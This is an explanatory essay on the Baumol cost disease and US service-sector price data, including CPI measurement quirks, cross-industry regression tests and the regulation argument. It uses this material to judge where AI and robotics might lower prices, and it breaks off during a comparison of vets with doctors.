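# Using past price trends in service sectors to forecast where AI and robotics will cut prices

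## Why labour-intensive services become dearer, and how their prices are measured

Labour-intensive services, such as minding children, nursing older people, teaching and mending cars, are those whose cost is mostly people's working time. In the United States their prices have risen faster than the prices of manufactured goods since at least 1950. A forecast of where artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics will cut prices depends on why this happened. Machines that save working hours could reverse the trend if prices rose because nobody found a way to provide the services with fewer hours of work. But the machines might leave prices unchanged if the cause was laws that fix how many people must do the work and who may do it.

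Price changes vary widely across goods and services. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) takes US consumer prices from the national accounts for 1950 to 2016 and removes general inflation to get real prices. A rise in an item's real price means that its price rose faster than consumer prices on average.

| Good or service | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) | Average change per year |
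|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 | +2.7% |
| Elementary and secondary schooling | 534 | +2.6% |
| Healthcare; professional services | more than 300 | +1.7% or more |
| Car repair | 175 | +0.9% |
| All consumer services | 157 | +0.7% |
| All consumer goods | 53 | −1.0% |
| New vehicles | about 50 | −1.0% |
| Home appliances | about 14 | −2.9% |

The yearly rates are the compound growth rates of the indexes. They are small, but service prices rose 1.7 percentage points a year faster than goods prices, which tripled the price of services relative to goods over 66 years.

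Cars give the cleanest comparison in the table because the same person buys both the car and the repair. A new car costs half what it did, and a repair costs three-quarters more. The two prices have kept diverging. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for October, with 1982–84 as 100, new vehicles are at 180.0, car maintenance and repair at 471.4, and all items together at 337.5. Relative to all items, the price of new vehicles is therefore 47 percent lower than in 1982–84, and the price of repairs is 40 percent higher. The real price of repairs has risen by about 0.8 percent a year, close to the rate since 1950.

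"Services" is a loose label, though. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, classes a product as a service if it cannot be stored and is consumed where and when people buy it. Phone service, air travel and car rental all qualify, and Helland and Tabarrok point out that they are the only services in those data whose real prices fell much. None of them needs much worker time per customer. The labour share of cost, meaning the part that pays for people's work, is therefore a better guide for a forecaster than whether an item is classed as a service.

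### The Baumol effect

*You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* (Vincent, 2026) describes a dispute over economist Mark Perry's popular chart of US prices since 2000. Some readers point out that government is heavily involved in the sectors where prices rose. Others, including Vincent, think uneven growth in productivity (output per unit of input) explains the chart's basic shape. Labour productivity is output per hour of work.

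The productivity explanation began with Baumol and Bowen (1966), who asked in *Performing Arts* why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. They observed that output per hour in the American economy had risen by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but that live performance left little room for saving labour, because the performer's labour is what the audience pays for. Their best-known illustration, which New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Its four players put in three person-hours of work, and nobody has found a way to perform it with much less.

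A year later Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a model of a whole economy. The model has a progressive sector, where output per hour grows at a steady rate, and a stagnant sector, where it does not grow. "Stagnant" is also used more loosely for a sector whose productivity grows more slowly than the economy's average. Workers can move between the two sectors, so wages in both rise together.

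In a hypothetical town, labour is the only cost and workers earn $20 an hour. A factory worker makes one lamp an hour, so a lamp costs $20. Four musicians take 45 minutes to play a quartet, which is three hours of labour, so a performance costs $60. If output per hour in the lamp factory and wages there both grow by 2 percent a year, both double in 35 years. The factory worker then earns $40 an hour and makes two lamps an hour, so a lamp still costs $20. The quartet still takes three hours of labour, but the musicians must also earn $40 an hour or they would eventually leave for the factory. A performance therefore costs $120. If lamps stand for nearly everything people buy, there has been no general inflation, and the quartet's real price has doubled.

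This is the Baumol effect, in which a service's real price rises because wages follow productivity elsewhere while the service's own productivity grows slowly. Concerts become dearer because productivity rises in the lamp factory, which is why Helland and Tabarrok advise looking at the progressive sector to understand prices in the stagnant one. In Baumol's algebra, the cost of the stagnant output relative to the progressive output grows at the difference between the two rates of productivity growth. If the factory's productivity grows by 2 percent a year and the players' doesn't grow at all, the relative price of a concert rises by about 2 percent a year. If the players produced half a percent more music per hour each year, it would still rise by about 1.5 percent, so a service can become more productive every year and still become dearer.

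The size of the service sector affects how much each real price changes. Suppose the townspeople had started by spending half their money on lamps and half on quartets. The same basket then costs 50 percent more after 35 years. Measured against that basket, the quartet's real price has risen by a third and the lamp's has fallen by a third, though the quartet's price has still doubled relative to the lamp's. Real prices are relative prices, so they cannot all fall, and a forecast that AI will lower the real price of everything must be wrong. If AI makes most things cheaper, those whose costs it reduces least must become dearer relative to the rest.

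The effect of new technology on service prices therefore depends on which sectors adopt it. In Vincent's version of the model, faster productivity growth in software raises wages generally and makes hospitals and colleges more expensive relative to everything else. Automation within hospitals or colleges pushes their relative prices down. A forecaster who expects AI to transform programming but not nurseries should expect the real price of nursery care to rise faster than before.

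Vincent uses the model to reproduce the fan shape of Perry's chart without including subsidies or regulations. But the productivity growth rates in that exercise (18 percent a year for televisions, zero for hospital services) are illustrative choices, not estimates. The exercise shows that uneven productivity growth can produce such a chart. Statistical tests on measured productivity are needed to determine how much of the real chart uneven growth explains.

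There is also some reason to doubt the assumption that wages move together. Baumol thought it realistic in the long run, because no occupation can fall behind indefinitely unless it is disappearing. Yet by Helland and Tabarrok's own figures, the real incomes of American physicians and nurses tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers hardly rose. Vincent concedes that care workers overlap little with the high-productivity labour market and that wages there do less to raise their pay. The general rise in wages is therefore a poor guide to how pay changed in a low-paid service.

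Baumol's boldest claim is that technology, more than historical accident, decides which activities are stagnant. In some work, labour is only a means of making the product. The buyer of an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours went into it. In other work, the labour is itself the product, or people judge quality by the amount of it, as parents do when they ask about class size. Baumol called this distinction a matter of degree, and retailing is an example. He put it in the stagnant group even though self-service and the supermarket had already raised output per shop worker, because he thought such gains could not continue year after year. That was a judgement about future technology, and anyone forecasting the effects of AI has to make the same kind of judgement for each service.

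New technology may also provide a substitute for a service without changing the service itself. Helland and Tabarrok put a concert ticket at about $100 and a recording of the same piece at between nothing and $10. Recordings have made music far cheaper, though a quartet still takes as long as ever to perform. Teaching software could likewise make learning cheaper while leaving classroom teaching unchanged. The price of a year at school would then keep rising, and the saving would appear in another price series, or in none if the software were free.

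Baumol expected stagnant services that people could do without to shrink into luxuries or pass to amateurs, as with hand-worked furniture and the running of stately houses. He expected essential ones to absorb a growing share of the workforce. Helland and Tabarrok describe another reason essential services become dearer. As incomes rise, people spend a larger share of them on schooling and health, and these growing sectors must draw in workers and other resources less suited to the job. This would raise prices even if productivity grew at the same rate everywhere.

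### Splitting a price rise into its parts

The lamp town had only one cost and no profit. Real services also pay for rent, equipment and insurance, and their owners add a markup, the ratio of price to cost. With these included, any change in price splits into parts that add up by definition. Price growth equals the growth of input prices, each weighted by its share of cost, minus productivity growth, plus any growth in the markup. For a service with two kinds of input:

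*g*(P) = *s* × *g*(W) + (1 − *s*) × *g*(X) − *g*(A) + *g*(M)

*g* is growth per year, P is the price, *s* is the labour share of cost, W is hourly pay, X is the price of everything else the provider buys, A is total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs together) and M is the markup. Subtracting general inflation from the growth of P gives the growth of the real price.

Suppose labour makes up 70 percent of a nursery's costs. Over a year, pay rises by 4 percent, other input prices rise by 2 percent, productivity improves by 0.5 percent and the markup stays the same. The price then rises by 2.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.9 percent. With general inflation at 2.5 percent, the real price rises by 0.4 percent. In the quartet example, *s* is 1, pay grows by 2 percent and the other terms are zero.

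Each test of a price trend examines one term of this identity. Comparisons of productivity growth across industries test A, studies of worker shortages bear on W, and studies of market power bear on M. Subsidies can also affect M, because the fee can be below cost where a government pays part of the cost, and it rises when the government withdraws that support.

The identity is only an accounting relation, however, and does not show why its terms change. A law that requires more staff per child (a staffing-ratio rule) appears as lower productivity, and a licence that keeps newcomers out of a trade appears as higher pay or a higher markup. Slow productivity growth and regulation can therefore both be correct explanations of why a service became dear, because regulation may be the reason productivity grew slowly. Much of the dispute over the price charts overlooks this. It is the most important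 point for a forecaster, because a low A looks the same in the data whether it comes from the nature of the work or from a statute, but the two respond quite differently to automation.

### How to read a price series

A forecaster has to be sure what the price series measures before testing any term, because several measurement choices can change the apparent trend by as much as the effect under study.

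A service's price can rise faster than inflation without the service becoming less affordable to an average worker. Helland and Tabarrok compare the cost of performing a Beethoven quartet in 1826 and 2010. It takes four players 40 minutes, or about 2.66 hours of work in total. At an average production worker's hourly wage, which rose from $1.14 to $26.44 after adjusting for inflation, the cost of that labour went from $3.02 to $70.33. The real price rose 23-fold, but an average worker had to work 2.66 hours to pay for the performance in both years.

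Comparing a price with wages also gives a rough check on the Baumol effect. If a service takes the same hours as before and its workers' pay keeps pace with everyone else's, its price should rise in line with wages, or slightly more slowly as its equipment gets cheaper. If the price rises faster than wages for decades, there must be another cause, such as more hours per customer, faster pay growth for its own staff, more expensive premises or a bigger markup. By Helland and Tabarrok's figures, average real income among employed Americans rose by about half between 1960 and 2016. The dates do not quite match the price table, but the increase for car repair, three-quarters since 1950, is fairly close to that. Higher education is up nearly sixfold, so the simple form of the Baumol effect cannot be the whole explanation for its price.

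The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks what urban households pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which also covers what employers and government programmes pay on households' behalf, chiefly for healthcare. PCE inflation has usually been lower than CPI inflation, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *I Say CPI, You Say PCE*, although the gap has narrowed since the 2000s. In *A Reconciliation between the Consumer Price Index and the Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index*, McCully, Moyer and Stewart put the gap at 0.4 percentage points a year between early 2002 and mid-2007. Almost half of it came from differences in the formulas that combine individual prices. Differences in weights, above all the weight on rent,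 more than accounted for the rest, while differences in coverage slightly narrowed the gap.

A difference of four-tenths of a point a year compounds to 17 percent over 40 years, and is about half the yearly real rise in the price of car repair. Dividing a CPI series by the all-items CPI, or a PCE series by the total PCE index, avoids the distortion that comes from mixing the two systems.

**List price or price paid.** Many students at American colleges pay less than the list price. Around 2015, the average student at a public college paid about $16,000 a year including room and board, while list prices of $35,000 or $50,000 were easy to find even at state universities. Colleges had raised list prices but gave discounts based on family income, so list prices rose faster than what the average student paid.

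The price students paid also rose faster than the cost of their education. Their share of the cost at public institutions went from about 50 percent in 2000 to nearly 75 percent in 2015. That shift alone would have raised the price by about half, even if spending per student had not changed. The higher-education figure of 586 in the table measures tuition and fees, so it includes any such shift. Teaching software will not reverse the part of the rise that came from a change in who pays.

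**Changes in quality.** A domestic microwave oven cost $1,295 in 1955, or about $11,600 in 2016 money, and a better one now costs $129. Helland and Tabarrok call this a tenfold fall, which is the ratio of the unadjusted prices. After inflation the fall is closer to ninetyfold, even without accounting for the improvement in the oven. Quality changes are harder to account for in services. Vincent notes that medical treatment has improved in ways that official productivity figures largely miss, so part of the measured rise in its price reflects better results. Cars have become more reliable and need fewer repairs, so the cost of maintaining one has risen less than the price of each repair.

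Many popular charts show spending per person, which is price multiplied by quantity. US public schools are the standard example. Their real spending per pupil doubled between 1980 and 2007, from $6,920 to $13,992, mostly because schools paid more for each hour of staff time. The amount of staff time per pupil rose by only 25 percent, from 10.0 to 12.5 staff per 100 pupils. The extra spending can look wasted because the mathematics results of 17-year-olds stayed within a band of about 3 percent from 1978 to 2012, but most of it reflects the higher price of staff time.

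Helland and Tabarrok conclude that the additional staff explain a quarter of the increase, because they compare a 25 percent rise in staffing with a 100 percent rise in spending. Total spending is staffing multiplied by spending per staff member, so it is fairer to compare growth rates, which attribute nearly a third of the increase to staffing. Real spending per staff member, including buildings and books, rose from $69,200 to about $112,000, or 1.8 percent a year, close to the 2 percent in the quartet example.

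The two parts call for different forecasts. Labour-saving technology could relieve the pressure from rising spending per member of staff. The additional staff, however, were chosen by school boards, voters or legislators, perhaps for good reason. Helland and Tabarrok cite research by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger in which pupils who had fewer classmates per teacher earned more as adults. People who chose more staff per pupil while staff were becoming more expensive may not choose fewer because software has improved. Whether to record their choice as extra quantity, better quality or lower productivity is partly a matter of convention. If the unit of output is a pupil-year, 25 percent more staff counts as a fall in productivity.

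### Gaps and new names in the current US data

CPI series downloaded at the end of 2026 will have a gap at October 2025, because the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November and nobody collected October's prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains how the Bureau dealt with this. For goods and services other than housing, it carried September's prices forward into October, then compared November's prices with them. When prices are rising, this makes October too low, but the November figure includes the missed increase.

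The rent index took longer to recover. The Bureau visits each group of rented homes every six months, so it had to carry October's rents forward from April 2025, which left the index flat for the month. From November it added normal monthly changes to a level that was too low, and the error lasted until it returned to the October group in April 2026. The shelter index jumped by 0.6 percent that month and has not risen by more than 0.4 percent in any month since. Because shelter makes up 35 percent of the CPI, the all-items index was a little too low from November 2025 to March 2026, and any real price calculated from it for those months is a little too high.

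Because of the gap, the October 2026 release also has no 12-month change for most items. The exceptions, such as new vehicles and petrol, rely on data from outside the Bureau's surveys. Annual averages for 2025 use only eleven months of data. For seasonal adjustment, the Bureau estimated the missing month as the geometric mean of September and November. A forecaster can do the same or compare September figures across years.

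Changes in series names can also cause mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index series title changes, since 2018* records that "Care of invalids and elderly at home" became "Home health care" on 11 February 2026. "Child care and nursery school" had become "Day care and preschool" in February 2020. A search under the new name alone can miss older tables and lead a forecaster to think that the series is new. Searching by identifier is safer, because the identifiers did not change (SEMD03 for home care, SEEB03 for child care).

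Base years cause similar confusion. In the October 2026 release, the index is 466.6 for hospital services and 441.3 for physicians' services. The hospital index starts from 100 in December 1996 and the physicians' index from 100 in 1982–84, so hospital prices took about 13 fewer years to rise by a similar proportion. In May 2026 the Bureau moved several more series to a base of December 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rebasing of Selected Consumer Price Index Series*. It recalculated each series back to its beginning, which preserves the growth rates, but data downloaded before the change must be rescaled before being combined with newer data.

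## Testing whether slow productivity growth explains a price trend

A forecaster can check whether the Baumol effect explains a price rise by comparing many industries. If slow productivity growth raises prices, they should have risen most in the industries where productivity grew least. Several economists have found this pattern in US data. Their evidence is good for factories but weaker for hospitals and nurseries, where statisticians struggle to measure output at all. A past trend may not continue even if the explanation for it is correct, as US doctors' fees and college tuition have shown since about 2010.

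### Comparing industries

The forecaster starts with a list of industries and one long period that covers all of them, then calculates each industry's average yearly growth in productivity and in price. Each industry is plotted as a point, and a straight line is fitted through the points. The slope is the change in yearly price growth that goes with one extra percentage point of productivity growth. Productivity growth carries a minus sign in the accounting identity for price growth, so the slope should be −1 if pay, other input prices and markups grow at the same pace in every industry. In that case buyers receive the whole of each productivity gain as a lower price, whereas a slope of zero would mean that workers and owners keep the gains.

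Suppose the line puts price growth at 3.5 percent a year for an industry with no productivity growth, and its slope is −1. Prices in an industry whose productivity grew by 0.5 percent a year should then have risen by 3 percent a year. If they rose by 4.5 percent, the extra 1.5 percentage points need another explanation. The slope shows whether the Baumol effect operates across the economy, but a service's distance from the line matters more for forecasting its price.

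*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006), which used data on 67 US industries from 1948 to 2001, set the pattern for later work. On average across all versions of the regression, an industry whose productivity grew one percentage point a year faster had price growth almost one point slower, according to Hartwig (2010), who repeated the exercise for Switzerland in *'Baumol's Diseases'*. Nordhaus concluded that "consumers capture virtually all the gains from technological change". Output also grew about 0.7 points faster for each extra point of productivity growth, so Americans bought relatively less of what had become more expensive.

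The line was much flatter in Hartwig's Swiss data for 1991 to 2007, with a slope that averaged about −0.2 across the different versions. In the version that compares 42 industries over the whole period, the slope was −0.40 with a standard error of 0.065. The range within two standard errors of the estimate, which usually contains the true slope, runs from about −0.53 to −0.27. Swiss industries with slow productivity growth did have faster price growth, but buyers seem to have received less than half of the productivity gains. A forecaster therefore can't assume a slope close to −1 for every country and period.

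Helland and Tabarrok repeated the test using total factor productivity for 139 US industries, including many services, from 1987 to 2016. Again, prices clearly tended to rise more slowly in industries where productivity grew faster. Computer makers had large productivity gains and falling prices, while in pharmaceuticals measured productivity fell and prices rose. Growth in regulation had no comparable link with prices.

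Their most useful addition was to sort the industries into 16 groups, by quartile of productivity growth and quartile of graduates' share of the workforce. Prices rose most, by a clear margin, in the group with the lowest productivity growth and the most graduates. Where productivity grew fastest, prices rose little, even in industries with many graduates. Graduates' pay had been rising faster than other workers' pay, and an industry could absorb the extra cost only if its productivity was growing too. Chip design still gets cheaper even though it employs highly paid people. Bus drivers have hardly become more productive, but their pay has lagged, which has held costs down.

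This fits the earlier doubt about whether all wages move together. Slow productivity growth raises a service's price only to the extent that employers have to match pay elsewhere. Care of children and older people employs relatively few graduates, so the same pattern implies a smaller price rise there than in universities or hospitals.

The size of the productivity gap matters as well as its direction. By Helland and Tabarrok's figures, labour productivity in US manufacturing grew sixfold between 1950 and 2010 relative to health, education and government services together. The price of healthcare relative to consumer goods rose by roughly the same factor between 1950 and 2016. The price of schooling relative to goods rose tenfold, more than the productivity gap can explain. Caroline Hoxby, one of the economists in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, thinks economists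 greatly overstate the Baumol effect's importance for education costs. The comparison gives her view some support, though it is rough because the productivity figure combines schools with hospitals and government offices.

### When the price index creates the correlation

Statisticians rarely count an industry's output directly. They divide customers' spending by a price index and treat the result as real output. Productivity is that output divided by hours worked or by all inputs. The same price index is therefore used to measure both price growth and productivity growth, so an error that overstates one understates the other.

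Suppose spending on dentistry grows by 6 percent a year and dentists' hours by 2 percent. If the price index rises by 5 percent, real output grows by about 1 percent and output per hour falls by about 1 percent. But suppose the index missed improvements in fillings worth 2 percent a year. Then the true price rose by about 3 percent, real output grew by about 3 percent, and output per hour rose by about 1 percent. The error makes measured price growth two percentage points too high and measured productivity growth two points too low, which moves dentistry along a line with a slope of −1 on the plot.

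Enough errors of this kind would produce a downward slope across industries with no Baumol effect at all. If the errors have nothing to do with true productivity growth, the result is a weighted average:

measured slope = (1 − *w*) × true slope + *w* × (−1)

Here *w* is the share of the variation in measured productivity growth that comes from errors in the price index. If the true slope is zero and a fifth of the variation is error, the measured slope is −0.2, the same as the Swiss average. If the true slope is −1, the errors don't change it. We therefore can't tell from a slope near −1 alone whether it comes from a strong Baumol effect or from very bad data.

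Nordhaus dealt with this by running the regressions separately on 28 industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, most of them in manufacturing. A tonne of steel changes little from year to year, so a price index for steel is less prone to error. The average slope of just under one includes these regressions. If index errors were producing the whole result, the slope should have been much closer to zero in the industries with few errors.

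The same check on Hartwig's Swiss figures gives a mixed result. Over the whole period, the slope was steeper among 24 well-measured industries (−0.48) than among all 42 (−0.40), the opposite of what index errors would produce. But when Hartwig split the years into four short periods, the slope among the well-measured industries shrank to −0.09, which chance could easily explain. Long averages are safer because some errors cancel out over time and booms and slumps disturb productivity for only a few years.

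This reply covers few services. The economist Zvi Griliches, who introduced the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable sectors, classed construction, trade, finance, government and most other services as unmeasurable. Nordhaus's check therefore establishes the link between productivity and prices mainly for goods such as steel. Extending it to hospitals and nurseries requires assuming that they set prices in much the same way. Helland and Tabarrok's 139 industries include services, but their data also contain the index errors that Nordhaus's check was meant to exclude. The pharmaceutical data probably contain such errors, since they show productivity falling over three decades in which companies introduced many better drugs.

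Measurement errors would have to total about 3 percentage points a year to explain a sixfold productivity gap over 60 years. *Baumol's disease and health care inflation*, a University of Alabama dissertation, found that official figures for health inflation are off by up to 1 point a year and that health prices still grew much faster than other prices. An error of 1 point would explain a third of the productivity gap and more than half of the rise in the real price of healthcare, if that rise was about 1.7 percent a year. According to a 2016 Brookings review of the research, health prices may even have fallen relative to other prices once adjusted for better treatment. The Baumol effect in healthcare is therefore probably real but smaller than the raw indexes suggest.

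When public services have no market price, national accounts have often measured their output by the cost of the inputs. This convention puts measured productivity growth near zero, so these services look stagnant however well or badly they perform.

For a single service, a forecaster can test for the Baumol effect without price data by counting staff hours per customer, such as per child or per patient, and comparing staff pay with wages elsewhere. If hours per customer have stayed level for decades and pay has kept up with other wages, the Baumol effect is at work. If hours per customer have risen, as they have in American schools, the forecaster has to find out who decided to add them.

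### Tests on health spending

Because health price indexes are so unreliable, Hartwig looked for a test that doesn't use them. *What Drives Health Care Expenditure?* (2008) assumes that health workers' pay grows with pay in general. If healthcare is stagnant, health spending should then grow faster when wages outrun productivity across the economy. Hartwig subtracted national productivity growth from national wage growth and compared the difference with the growth of health spending in 19 rich countries. Spending grew faster where the difference was larger.

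A more recent version, *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* (Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist, 2024), covers 23 countries from 1971 to 2019. For each additional percentage point by which wage growth exceeded productivity growth, real health spending per person tended to grow about 0.7 points faster. The link held across nearly 80,000 regressions with different sets of other variables. With a method that limits the influence of outliers, it was stronger for long-term care (0.92) than for acute care (0.69), as expected if long-term care depends more on people's time. The economists call these results correlations and do not claim to have identified causes.

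But the test has a serious limit. After adjustment for inflation, the gap between wage growth and productivity growth equals the growth in labour's share of national income, which averaged 0.0 percent a year in their own data for these countries. Multiplying that by 0.7 still gives zero. The test confirms that health spending follows wages up and down from year to year, which is one link in the Baumol effect, but it cannot explain why spending grew for half a century.

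Bates and Santerre (2013), in *Does the U.S. health care sector suffer from Baumol's cost disease?*, applied Hartwig's approach to the 50 US states for 1980 to 2009. Health costs also rose more quickly when wages grew faster than productivity, but the effect was small. Celebi and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to a correction that Bates and Santerre took from Carsten Colombier, which makes the coefficient about ten times smaller. Colombier (2012), in *Drivers of Health Care Expenditure*, concluded that the Baumol effect raises health spending "only to a minor extent" and that governments therefore have more room to control that spending than Baumol thought. Helland and Tabarrok cite Hartwig, Bates and Santerre, and a later version of Colombier's study as showing that the effect is always important, which is a considerably stronger claim than Colombier's own summary in 2012.

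Other economists reject the result. Atanda and Reed (2020), in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, reproduced Hartwig's numbers but argued that he had tested the wrong hypothesis and that the right one fails badly on the same data. Hartwig disputed this in *A Reply to Atanda and Reed*. Atanda, Menclova and Reed (2018), in *Is Health Care Infected by Baumol's Cost Disease?*, had already tested a different version of the model on 28 countries and 14 groups of US industries. They found little support for it after removing the correlation that arises when two series merely happen to rise together.

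That last problem is common in this field. Wages, productivity, incomes and health spending all rose for decades, so almost any pair of them will appear related. These national tests deserve less weight than the comparison of industries, which at least uses differences between industries over the same years. A shared upward trend cannot create those differences.

### The rival explanation from rising incomes

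Productivity growth also makes people richer, and richer people may want more healthcare. Helland and Tabarrok discuss the best-known version of this view, a 2007 model by Robert Hall and Charles Jones. In the model, as people acquire more possessions, each new one adds less to their lives, while an extra year to enjoy them all becomes more valuable. It therefore makes sense for people to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Hall and Jones calculated that health could reasonably take 30 percent or more of American spending by 2050.

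The Baumol effect and Hall and Jones's model both predict higher spending. In the Baumol effect, each consultation becomes more expensive. In Hall and Jones's model, people buy more consultations, scans and operations, and the model gives no reason for prices to rise in the long run. If rising prices are the main cause of higher spending, automation that saves labour should slow spending growth. If people are choosing more care, lower prices may lead them to buy even more, and a forecast could be right about falling prices but badly wrong about spending.

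Helland and Tabarrok reply that health prices have risen in most countries, which Hall and Jones's model can explain only by adding an outside cause. They also cite a test by Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo that separates the effect of income from that of productivity. When oil prices jump, incomes rise in the parts of the United States that have oil, for reasons unrelated to the productivity of American industry. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent rise in local income raised health spending by about 7 percent, so health spending fell as a share of income. The upper end of their 95 percent confidence interval was 11 percent, and even at that figure, a doubling of incomes would raise health spending only from, say, 15 percent of income to 16 percent.

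This is strong evidence against income as the main cause, but it leaves out the effect of income on invention. A boom in Texas lets Texans buy more of the existing treatments, while growth across a whole rich country also gives companies more reason to invent new ones. Regional comparisons miss this effect because patients everywhere get the same inventions. Colombier nevertheless reached a similar conclusion from national data and classed healthcare as a necessity, meaning that spending on it grows more slowly than income.

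Data on schools allow a test that uses only quantities, which again avoids the price index. *Disease or Utopia?* (Chen and Moul, 2014) examined the number of teachers per pupil in the United States. Productivity growth in factories should have led schools to hire more teachers per pupil if it acted mainly by making people richer, and fewer if it acted mainly by making teachers more expensive. The paper found that higher manufacturing productivity reduced the number of teachers per pupil, which favours the Baumol effect. The number still rose over the long run, so other forces must have more than offset the effect of teachers becoming more expensive.

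Helland and Tabarrok see a further sign of the Baumol effect when people buy more of a service even as its price rises. Productivity growth elsewhere also raises incomes, so people can afford the higher price, whereas a rise in cost alone should make them buy less. For example, American schools have more teachers per pupil than in 1970, and classroom aides have gone from almost none to about one for every five teachers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rising incomes without a productivity gap would have the same effect, and so would subsidies.

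### Whether the trend continues

Average productivity growth across all services is a poor guide to any one of them. In 2003 Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth announced that "Baumol's disease", an older name for the Baumol effect, had been cured. They found that after 1995 labour productivity in American services had grown about as fast as in the rest of the economy, helped by information technology. But much of the gain came from shops, wholesalers and finance, and the real price of healthcare kept rising for another six years.

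The Noahpinion essay *Service costs aren't exploding anymore*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, shows that in 2009 US health prices stopped rising faster than consumer prices overall, and that after the pandemic they rose more slowly, as measured by the PCE index. In the CPI, medical prices kept outpacing other prices through the 2010s and slowed only after the pandemic. Smith prefers the PCE index because its compilers do more to adjust for better treatment. Health spending as a share of the economy was no higher in 2024 than in 2009, though Americans were receiving more care.

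College prices changed direction too. Published tuition has fallen in real terms since the pandemic. After financial aid, private non-profit colleges cost less in real terms than in the mid-2000s, and public ones cost about the same. Smith attributes the change mainly to falling demand, since enrolment peaked in 2010 and then declined. There is more doubt about when the change began than about whether it happened, because Helland and Tabarrok's series for public colleges was still rising in 2015. The two sources probably differ because they treat financial aid differently.

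Doctors' fees, as the CPI records them, show what these changes would have done to a forecast.

| | 1982–84 | 2010 average | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' services | 100 | 331.3 | 441.3 |
| All items | 100 | 218.1 | 337.5 |
| Real price of physicians' services | 100 | 152 | 131 |
| Real price if the trend to 2010 had continued | | 152 | 196 |

The real price rose by just under 1.6 percent a year up to 2010. A forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted a further rise of almost a third by October 2026. Instead the price fell by 14 percent, so the forecast price would have been 50 percent too high, even though the forecast rested on 27 years of steady data and a respectable theory.

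Not every health price behaved like this. The CPI for hospital services has risen to 4.7 times its December 1996 level, while consumer prices overall have slightly more than doubled. Forecasts of health spending were also wrong. In 2017 the United States spent $2,000 less per person on health than officials had projected before the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance and tried to control costs. A commentary that Smith quotes credits the law with the whole saving, but the gap may equally be due to a poor projection.

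Smith argues that the broader change happened because the productivity gap closed. Between 1987 and 2011, output per hour more than doubled in American manufacturing and rose by 70 percent in the economy as a whole. Around 2008, manufacturing productivity stopped growing while overall productivity kept rising, so services must have improved faster than before. Baumol's model predicts that a service's relative price will level off when the productivity gap disappears, as several did. The change is therefore consistent with the model, though it contradicts the popular belief that services always get more expensive.

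A stall in manufacturing productivity should have slowed price growth in every stagnant service at about the same time. But Smith notes that child care kept becoming less affordable. Car repair prices also kept rising at close to their old rate. The slowdowns in doctors' fees and tuition must therefore have had causes of their own. Smith suggests the 2010 law or a growing refusal to pay higher prices for health care, and falling enrolment for colleges. The stall in manufacturing may have contributed to all of these slowdowns without being the main cause of any.

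The trend should also weaken for services in general, because they now make up more of the overall price level against which each service's price is compared. Helland and Tabarrok point out that services grew from about 60 percent of the US economy in 1950 to about 80 percent in 2018. Suppose service prices keep rising 1.7 points a year faster than goods prices, as they did from 1950 to 2016. The average service's real price, meaning its price relative to the overall price level, then rises each year by that gap multiplied by the share of goods in the economy. The rise is about 0.7 percent a year when goods are 40 percent of the economy, but only 0.3 percent when they are 20 percent. Extending the old real price trend would therefore roughly double the forecast rise, even if the gap between goods and services never changed.

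A forecaster does better to project three growth rates than to extend the past price trend: productivity growth in the service, pay growth for its workers, and productivity growth in the rest of the economy. In 2010, the third would have been the hardest to forecast, because manufacturing productivity had only just stalled and most people thought the stall was part of the recession.

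## Testing whether regulation explains a price trend

Productivity may grow slowly in a service because the law stops providers from changing how they work. The best-known version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who published a chart of real prices in March 2023 to argue that AI would not cause unemployment. He wrote that technology lowers prices and raises quality every year in lightly regulated sectors, but that innovation is "virtually forbidden" elsewhere (quoted in Mollman 2023). He concluded that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy" (quoted in BusinessNow.mt).

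Under the name pmarca, in *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, Andreessen then set out the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. Prices rise in health care, education and housing, which governments regulate and subsidise. They fall in consumer electronics, media and toys, which governments mostly leave alone.
2. Regulation restricts supply while subsidies add to demand, so prices rise. Rules that began as consumer protection end up protecting existing providers from new competitors.
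3. Those providers fear new technology most of all, and they use their influence over government to keep it out.
4. Regulated sectors will eventually employ nearly everyone. Most jobs are therefore safe from AI "regardless of how good AI gets", and prices in those sectors will keep rising.

The fourth step is close to Baumol's own prediction that essential stagnant services will absorb a growing share of the workforce. Andreessen and Baumol agree that technology has done little for productivity in these sectors, but disagree about why. The third step is the weak point, because Andreessen's main evidence that providers succeed in blocking technology is that their prices have risen, which is also what the argument is supposed to explain.

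A better test compares similar services under heavy and light regulation. If Andreessen is right, the lightly regulated ones should have become cheaper, or at least risen much less in price.

### Vets and doctors

Vets and doctors do similar work. Both train for years and advise customers who cannot easily judge which treatment is worth buying. But most pet owners pay the bill themselves, and government is much less involved in pet care. Einav, Finkelstein and Gupta (2016), in *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?*, used this contrast to ask whether insurance and government explain the growth of American health spending.

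One study used 84,341 yearly household records from a national spending survey for 1996 to 2012, keeping only households that spent something on pets. After inflation, average spending on pets rose by 60 percent over the period, and the same households' spending on their own health care rose by almost 50 percent. Their spending on housing and entertainment hardly changed. Fewer than 1 percent of pets had insurance.

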